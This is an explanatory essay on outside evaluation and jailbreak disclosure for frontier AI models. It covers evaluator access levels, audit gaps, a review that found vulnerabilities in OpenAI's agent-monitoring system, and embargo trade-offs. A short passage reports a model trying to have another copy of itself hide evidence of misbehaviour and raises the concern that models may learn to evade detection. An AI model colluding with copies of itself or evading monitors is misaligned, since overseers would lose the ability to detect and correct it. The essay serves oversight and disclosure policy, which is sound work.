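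Charnock and colleagues call AL1 black-box access, but an evaluator at this level can do much more than a customer. The evaluator can switch the filters off to measure how much protection they add. Seeing the raw reasoning also helps the evaluator distinguish a model that can't answer from one that is refusing. Charnock and colleagues still expect these evaluators to find only obvious weaknesses, because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of all possible messages.

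AL2 reduces the number of dangers that evaluators miss. Suppose the first word of a reply shows whether the model will comply with a harmful request, and the model complies one time in 10,000. An evaluator who sends the request 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the model comply. If the interface reports probabilities that small, an evaluator at AL2 could read the probability of compliance from a single query. Evaluators can also train away the model's refusals. If the model still can't explain how to make a weapon, a jailbreak probably couldn't get that explanation either.

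AL3 lets evaluators alter the model's internal calculations. Doing this to open-weight models has exposed harmful behaviour that ordinary queries did not reveal, but Charnock and colleagues found no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed-source model.

More time also helps evaluators avoid overstating a danger, because they can repeat a surprising test or correct a faulty one. The 20 business days come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic gave the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than a week, which is less time than even AL1 requires.

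Further work can also show that a weakness is worse than it first seemed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that the US institute CAISI found in the product ChatGPT Agent. CAISI at first believed attackers could not exploit them. After more analysis, its staff combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time.

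### Whether queries are enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send queries and read the answers will miss too much. They have to guess which inputs matter, so they can't reliably find rare failures. They also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can also tune the system to them.

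Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two further kinds of access. One is access to the model's internals, for the same reasons that justify full-knowledge tests. The other is what they call "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. An auditor who reads those results can see which weaknesses the developer already knew about and concentrate on what it didn't test.

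*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least query access. Responses to queries show how the system itself behaves, and query access carries less risk than deeper access. An auditor who read every design document without sending any queries would know how the safeguards were supposed to work, but not whether they did. Casper and colleagues' position is compatible with this, since they want deeper access in addition to queries.

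In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code alone, because a neural network's behaviour depends largely on its weights, but that doesn't justify withholding the weights or the internal test results.

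The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. An auditor can check that ten published jailbreaks no longer work by querying the finished product. To check that a filter stops most jailbreaks that work on the unfiltered model, the auditor must be able to turn the filter off. Testing whether the filter would still work if its design leaked requires someone who knows the design. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always disclose their access and methods, because readers need both to interpret the results.

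### What deeper access risks

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examined the risks of giving evaluators access to a company's AI systems. They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with funding from Google, and consulted 39 experts. They rated a risk as high if access is a primary means of carrying out an attack, medium if it helps meaningfully, and low if it contributes only indirectly. The table shows part of their risk matrix.

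| What the evaluator has access to | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
| The model's internals, to read | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| The model's internals, to change | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Low | Medium | High |
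| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Permission to change the model is the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an intruder could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden weakness that affects every user. Query access is rated high-risk for jailbreaks, but customers have it too, so an evaluator's account adds risk mainly when it gives access to a version without the usual safeguards.

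The high rating for accidental exposure of evaluation results matters for any plan to share them. A full report may list weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed, and each additional organisation that receives it increases the risk of a leak. If each of ten organisations had an independent 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10%.

The ratings are expert judgments, and Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative. Many of their examples of past incidents did not involve evaluators. In one of the closest cases, Meta distributed its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

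Developers can prevent that kind of leak by keeping the weights on their own computers. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which auditors could run any analysis they liked, including gradient attacks and retraining, without being able to copy the weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend passwords that expire automatically, logs of each session, background checks on evaluators' staff and contracts that require both sides to report breaches. Evaluators will still remember what they learned, so a company also has to trust them not to tell its competitors.

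Hurel and colleagues borrow the three access levels but place system prompts and the model's raw reasoning mainly at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. A contract or public summary should therefore list what the evaluator could access, not just the level.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

From July 21 to August 11, 2026, OpenAI tried hosting two outside researchers, according to a Reuters report that CNA carried on October 22. One came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the other from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They had access to internal code, documentation and some of the technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building.

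METR and Redwood examined the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, as it stood on or before July 21, and found several new vulnerabilities. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood had been free to disclose redactions independently in some earlier evaluations, but not in this one. They said they expected more transparency in future.

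OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on its live systems, but they said they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during their visit, so the version it used afterwards differed somewhat from the one they had examined.

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to code, documents and conversations with staff. For a monitoring system, this may be more useful than access to the model's weights, because a reviewer can look for actions that the monitor never records. The visit lasted 16 business days, so the two researchers had at most 32 working days between them. They found real faults in that time, but it was probably not enough to show that few remain.

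The public learned much less than OpenAI did. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, adds that the evaluators did not intend the pilot to give full public transparency about the monitoring system. The pilot was meant to test deep access, and it showed that a company can give outsiders such access under tight physical security. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to employees'. That would improve the private report, but the public would benefit only if the publication rules improved too.

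METR had more freedom in an exercise earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote private reports as well as the public one. The public report describes the redactions and whether they affected METR's conclusions, so readers can judge how much they are missing.

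### What the law requires

The companies in these exercises took part voluntarily and negotiated the terms. Laws can give a regulator a right to information that the public doesn't get, but the EU and the American states differ in how much the regulator receives.

In the EU, companies can meet the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models by following a voluntary code. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company assesses a model's risks before putting it on the market and reports its measures to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, and must treat the information as confidential under Article 78 of the Act. The public gets a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, but the company can leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal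 sensitive commercial information. The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025.

The code also calls for outside evaluators with "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues believe AL1 is the minimum that would satisfy this provision, but acknowledge that the wording is open to interpretation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe the redaction and explain the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text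 for five years.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. A jailbreak that testers find before anyone is hurt would not normally count as a critical safety incident. So no official there routinely receives the full results of a safeguard test, although California has clearer rules than the EU about explaining redactions. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party safety assessments, but the governor vetoed it.

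New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The short deadline helps the authorities respond to an incident, but not check a company's claim that its safeguards work.

### The audit gap

A regulator can receive a complete report and still be unable to verify it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call this problem the audit gap. They rank access in five steps, from watching a model's behaviour, through documents, partial access and full access to its internals, to a state's own inspectors inside the company. For each law or guideline, they compare two levels:

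- **A** is the access that someone would need to check the evidence the rule accepts.
- **V** is the access that independent evaluators can usually get.

There is a gap only if V is lower than A, and it runs from V to A. Seth and Sankarapu rate the EU's rules amber, meaning that secure access arrangements could close the gap. They rate SB 53 red because independent evaluators do not routinely have the access needed to check its claims about catastrophic risk.

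These ratings involve a lot of interpretation. Neither law says what access its evidence requires, so Seth and Sankarapu had to infer this from the text. Their summary table lists the same kinds of evidence for both laws, behaviour and documents, yet gives the laws different colours. The ratings are more useful for identifying which claims are hard to check than for measuring how far each law falls short.

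The argument is strongest for claims that a model lacks some hidden property, such as a secret goal. A model that conceals its goal throughout a test produces the same record as a model without one. In the odds calculation that Kaur applied to red-teaming, a clean result would then multiply the odds of a hidden goal by one. Odds of 1 to 9 before the test would still be 1 to 9 afterwards, however many questions the evaluator asked.

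METR (2026) expresses a related worry in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Seth and Sankarapu suggest giving evaluators access to the model's internal activity as well. They cite an experiment in which simple detectors trained on that activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even with detectors this accurate, if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, about ten out of eleven flagged answers would be honest. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

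The gap is smaller for robustness, because an evaluator can see whether an attack produced a harmful answer. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient for specific claims about robustness, such as an upper limit on how often a stated set of attacks succeeds. Such tests cannot show that no universal jailbreak exists, and neither can FAR.AI's zeros.

The definition of "fragile assurance" applies to confidential tests of robustness. A safety claim is fragile under this definition if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the claim is stronger than the evidence supports. A fragile claim may still be true. If a company announces that private testers found no universal jailbreak, and nobody else can get the same access, the claim is fragile even if the testers did excellent work.

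### When to believe a confidential result

Readers who can't see the evidence have to judge the arrangement that produced it, starting with how much the evaluator depends on the developer. A non-profit that accepts no payment from AI companies may still need their permission to do its work, and a company that dislikes a report can decline the next evaluation. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure. So would having several evaluators, because a company would find it harder to drop all of them without attracting attention.

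Evaluators also rely on what the developer tells them. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results for GPT-5 were not misleading. OpenAI also stated that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. Such statements are weaker than evidence METR could inspect, but they are still useful, because a company that answers a specific question falsely has lied and can't claim that it forgot to mention the problem, as it could if nobody had asked.

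The developer and the evaluator should agree on a publication date and the permitted reasons for redactions before the evaluation starts, as the organisers of the unpublished US exercise could have done. Once the evaluator has found a serious weakness, the developer knows what it wants to leave out and has more reason to bargain over the wording. The agreement should also guarantee that the summary gives the evaluator's overall conclusion, and let the evaluator object publicly if the developer removes anything for a reason the agreement doesn't permit.

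Readers need to know that findings were redacted, even if they can't know what the findings were. Suppose a full report covers ten safeguards, eight that held and two that failed, and the developer removes the two failures. A summary describing eight successes would be accurate but badly misleading. If the evaluator could add that the developer had removed two findings, both about safeguards that failed, readers would know that the system had serious problems, while attackers would learn only that two unnamed safeguards had been weak.

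Sometimes even that sentence would reveal too much, for example if the system had only two safeguards. A regulator or government institute could then read the original and state publicly whether the summary is fair. The STREAM standard requires a similar statement for omitted details. In the OpenAI pilot, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions, so readers of the summary have no good way to judge whether anything important is missing.

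Finally, somebody other than the developer should check the repairs. The developer may have missed variations of an attack, or fixed a test version and not the one customers use. Evaluators could reserve a few days for this in the original contract and return a month later with the old attacks and some new variations. The public summary could then say, for example, that the developer reported fixing six weaknesses, and that the evaluators retested all six and found that five of the repairs held. If the evaluators haven't retested anything, the summary should say so, as METR and Redwood did.

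## Reporting weaknesses so that they can be fixed

People find many weaknesses outside planned evaluations. A researcher or customer may discover a jailbreak months after release, with no contract saying what to publish or who may redact it. They then have to decide whom to tell and how long to keep the finding private. Software security has an established procedure for this called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period.

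### How it works for software

Suppose a researcher finds that opening a specially prepared file makes a popular program run an attacker's code. The process usually has six steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw to the company in private, with the affected version and instructions for reproducing it.
2. The company acknowledges the report and tries to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic, for example, promises to acknowledge reports of security flaws in its own software within three business days.
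3. The company grades the severity, often on a shared scale called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, to decide how urgently to act.
4. Its engineers write a fix, test it and send it to users.
5. Meanwhile the researcher observes an embargo. Attackers can sometimes work out an attack from a public report or from the fix itself, so users need time to install the update.
6. When the embargo ends, the researcher publishes the finding and gets credit for it.

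Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, during which researchers could privately warn other affected companies. If an embargo had no end date, a company could put off an expensive fix indefinitely.

A flaw in a shared component may affect dozens of companies, and the researcher may not know who they all are. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has acted as a go-between since 1988. It receives reports, contacts the affected companies, helps arrange fixes and embargoes, and then publishes an advisory. Once CERT/CC has a report, no single company can suppress the finding. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC can also assign a CVE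 number, a shared identifier for the flaw.

### What changes with a jailbreak

A software company can check whether its product contains a faulty component, but a jailbreak has to be tried on each chatbot to see which ones it works on. This is worth doing, because the attacks that beat the most robust model in Gray Swan's competition often worked on the others. However, Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the Software Engineering Institute, says people who report a flaw don't usually check whether other companies' products share it.

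Jailbreaks are also harder to confirm. A jailbreak may work on only one attempt in five, or only with certain settings. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *FLARE-AI* that developers need to know the model's version, how the user reached it (through a website or another company's product, for example) and where the user was. Most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

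A fix may be only partial, because a reworded version of the jailbreak may still get past the repaired filter. The developer may never be able to say that the jailbreak no longer works in any form, which makes it hard to tie the end of an embargo to the fix.

The severity of a weakness depends on what the model can do. A jailbreak that makes one model write clumsy malware could be dangerous on its more capable successor, so the developer should reassess its severity after every major update. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, called for a disclosure process designed for machine learning.

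### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the available reporting channels in August 2026, and both have used them. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, has reported jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers including OpenAI, so he also has a stake in how much outside testing they accept. The table combines their findings with the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI published between March and August.

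| Company and subject | Channel | Who can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Bounty of up to $35,000 | Accepted applicants | No disclosure of any jailbreak without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks using Claude Fable 5 | Unpaid reporting programme | Anyone | No confidentiality agreement; finders coordinate the timing of publication and may warn other companies |
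| Anthropic, other jailbreaks | E-mail address | Anyone | None specific to jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology | Bounty of up to $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Confidentiality covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback button and legal complaint form | Anyone | No guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | E-mail address | Anyone | No guarantee of action |
| Meta | None in its security programme, which excludes jailbreaks | – | – |

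Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) confirms the strict terms for biology. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part, but need permission to reveal a jailbreak, the test questions or anything about the filters. Anthropic sets payments using an internal grading scheme. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, a universal jailbreak had to be a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI later extended the programme to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

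According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, OpenAI also has a bounty for other safety problems, but it told researchers that jailbreaks were out of scope and that it handled them in occasional private campaigns. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a researcher who can't join a bounty programme, or won't sign its agreement, has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that helps with chemical or biological weapons. This slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic, whose security policy of May 2026 gives an e-mail address for jailbreaks. But e-mailed reports may go unanswered. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated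 response.

They suggest that companies may ignore such reports because a written record of a known risk could be used against them in court. They cite legal scholars who have warned about this incentive but have no direct evidence that it explains any company's silence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that confidentiality makes sense while a jailbreak still works, but they object that it has no end date and that it's unclear how it applies to other companies. Someone who reports a jailbreak to Anthropic's biology programme and finds that it also works on a Google model can't be sure that the agreement allows them to warn Google. Companies have some reason to keep the details secret even after a fix, since a variation may still work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal allows for this by keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential. Researchers could still describe their work in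 general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could tell governments and other affected developers straight away.

### Google's objection

Google doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Longpre and colleagues say that Google's security bounty covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, and that Google sends reports of content violations to other channels.

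Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. They also tried Google's feedback tools. Users can mark an answer as unsafe or complain that it is illegal, but they can't describe the method that produced it. They also get no acknowledgement when they use the feedback button.

Quick repairs often leave the underlying weakness in place, as Google says, but that is a poor reason not to accept reports, because developers also need examples for long-term work. UK AISI's private report of its Boundary Point attack, for example, led Anthropic and OpenAI to build specific defences.

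### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a disagreement about the severity of one report led to a leading model being taken offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on both models on June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

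Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026) reports a similar view from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. She says the supposed jailbreak was just the request "Fix this code", and that she was the only outside expert to read the research. Her account supports Anthropic's, but people who haven't seen the research can't check either account.

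Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The repair took less than three weeks, which is evidence against Google's view that such work has to be slow, although the 99% figure doesn't cover variations of the technique.

Anthropic announced its open programme for cyber jailbreaks in the same post. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains why the company is more open about cyberattacks than about biology. The timing fits, but another possible reason is that defenders routinely share software vulnerabilities to get them fixed, whereas detailed knowledge about biological weapons has few comparable uses.

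### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic then drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. As Anthropic explains, the level comes from adding scores for four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
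- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the grade is CJS-0 regardless of the other answers. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would be graded CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

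The total sets a minimum level, which the grader may raise, for example if no fix is likely soon. This limits a company's ability to play down a finding, although the company still assigns the four scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale and want an independent expert to hear appeals against developers' grades.

On the scale's last question, a technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets full marks if it is public, so publishing an unrepaired jailbreak can raise its grade. When a jailbreak works on several equally capable models, each developer could also argue that attackers gain little from its model because they could get the same help from the others. To close this loophole, a shared standard should compare what attackers can do with the jailbroken model to what they could do if no developer's safeguards had failed.

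### The cost of sorting reports

In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI published advice for developers who invite the public to report ways around their safeguards. Both organisations support such programmes but warn that sorting and managing the reports can be expensive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

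Suppose a company receives 600 reports a month and spends half an hour trying to reproduce each one. That takes 300 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs. If only 12 of the reports describe something new and serious, the company spends 25 hours for each useful report.

Much of the advice would reduce the time spent checking reports. The NCSC and AISI recommend stating clearly what counts as a success, as OpenAI does with its five questions, so that people don't send in findings that can't qualify. They also want developers to look for weaknesses themselves and deal with the first ones they find before launching a programme. Each report should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through a unique ID. If IDs cut the checking time in the example to ten minutes per report, the total would fall to about eight hours for each useful report.

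A company also needs staff and procedures to act on what it learns. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* relays the warning that a company without mature security management may not handle the reports properly. The two agencies left several questions open, including how public these programmes should be and how companies should work together on attacks that transfer between models.

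### One report for several companies

FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool released in July 2026, addresses the problem of transfer. Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. The systems' forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports.

FLARE-AI requires reporters to fill in six fields and offers up to 30. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence, so the tool doesn't accept reports involving it and directs the reporter to the authorities. For other flaws, it produces a standard file that the reporter can download or send to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. If the reporter chooses CERT/CC, its staff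 review the report and, if warranted, coordinate disclosure with the affected companies.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that warning a dozen organisations by hand can take a day or more. At launch, they described their reporting tool as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

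Sending a working jailbreak to many recipients also increases the risk of a leak. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally by default, but it preselects recipients, and these can include public incident databases. Someone reporting a jailbreak that hasn't been fixed should remove those databases from the list until the embargo ends.

### Silence, an embargo or immediate publication

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on the models of three developers, A, B and C. After learning of it, A needs 5 days to fix it, B needs 30 and C needs 120. Each day there is a 0.2% chance that attackers discover the jailbreak themselves, or about 52% over a year. If the researcher publishes the method, attackers have it immediately.

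Count an exposed day whenever attackers know the method and one developer's system is still vulnerable. Without publication, a system that stays vulnerable for T days has an expected number of exposed days equal to

E(T) = Σ (1 − 0.998ᵗ), for t = 1 to T

The table gives the expected number over the first year.

| What the researcher does | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells only A and never publishes | Under 0.1 | 106.3 | 106.3 | 213 |
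| Publishes immediately | 5 | 30 | 120 | 155 |
| Tells all three and publishes after 90 days | Under 0.1 | 0.9 | 37.7 | 39 |
| Tells all three and never publishes | Under 0.1 | 0.9 | 13.4 | 14 |

Keeping a jailbreak from the public can produce the best or the worst result, depending on which companies the researcher tells. A confidentiality agreement that stops the researcher from warning B and C protects A's customers but leaves B's and C's exposed. In this example, telling only A is worse than immediate publication, but that depends on the chance of discovery. At 0.1% a day, telling only A would lead to 119 exposed days in the first year, compared with 155 from immediate publication. But B and C would still be vulnerable at the end of the year, and the total from telling only A would reach about 425 after two years.

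The comparison also makes immediate publication look better than it is, because it counts every day of exposure equally. A jailbreak that attackers discover themselves may be known only to a single group that keeps it secret, whereas anyone can use a published one.

Telling all three developers and never publishing looks best only if C still finishes its fix in 120 days without a deadline. If C took more than about 207 days, the 90-day embargo would be better. A deadline might also make C work faster. If C finished by day 90, the embargo would leave only about nine exposed days, and the public would learn what had happened.

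If C is honestly trying and can't finish in time, a coordinator such as CERT/CC could publish in two stages. On day 90 it would announce, without describing the method, that a universal jailbreak had affected three developers and that two had repaired it. Meanwhile, C could block a wider range of requests, including some harmless ones, or limit the riskiest uses to customers it has checked. After C's repair on day 120, the coordinator would try variations of the jailbreak on all three systems and then release a general description of the method.
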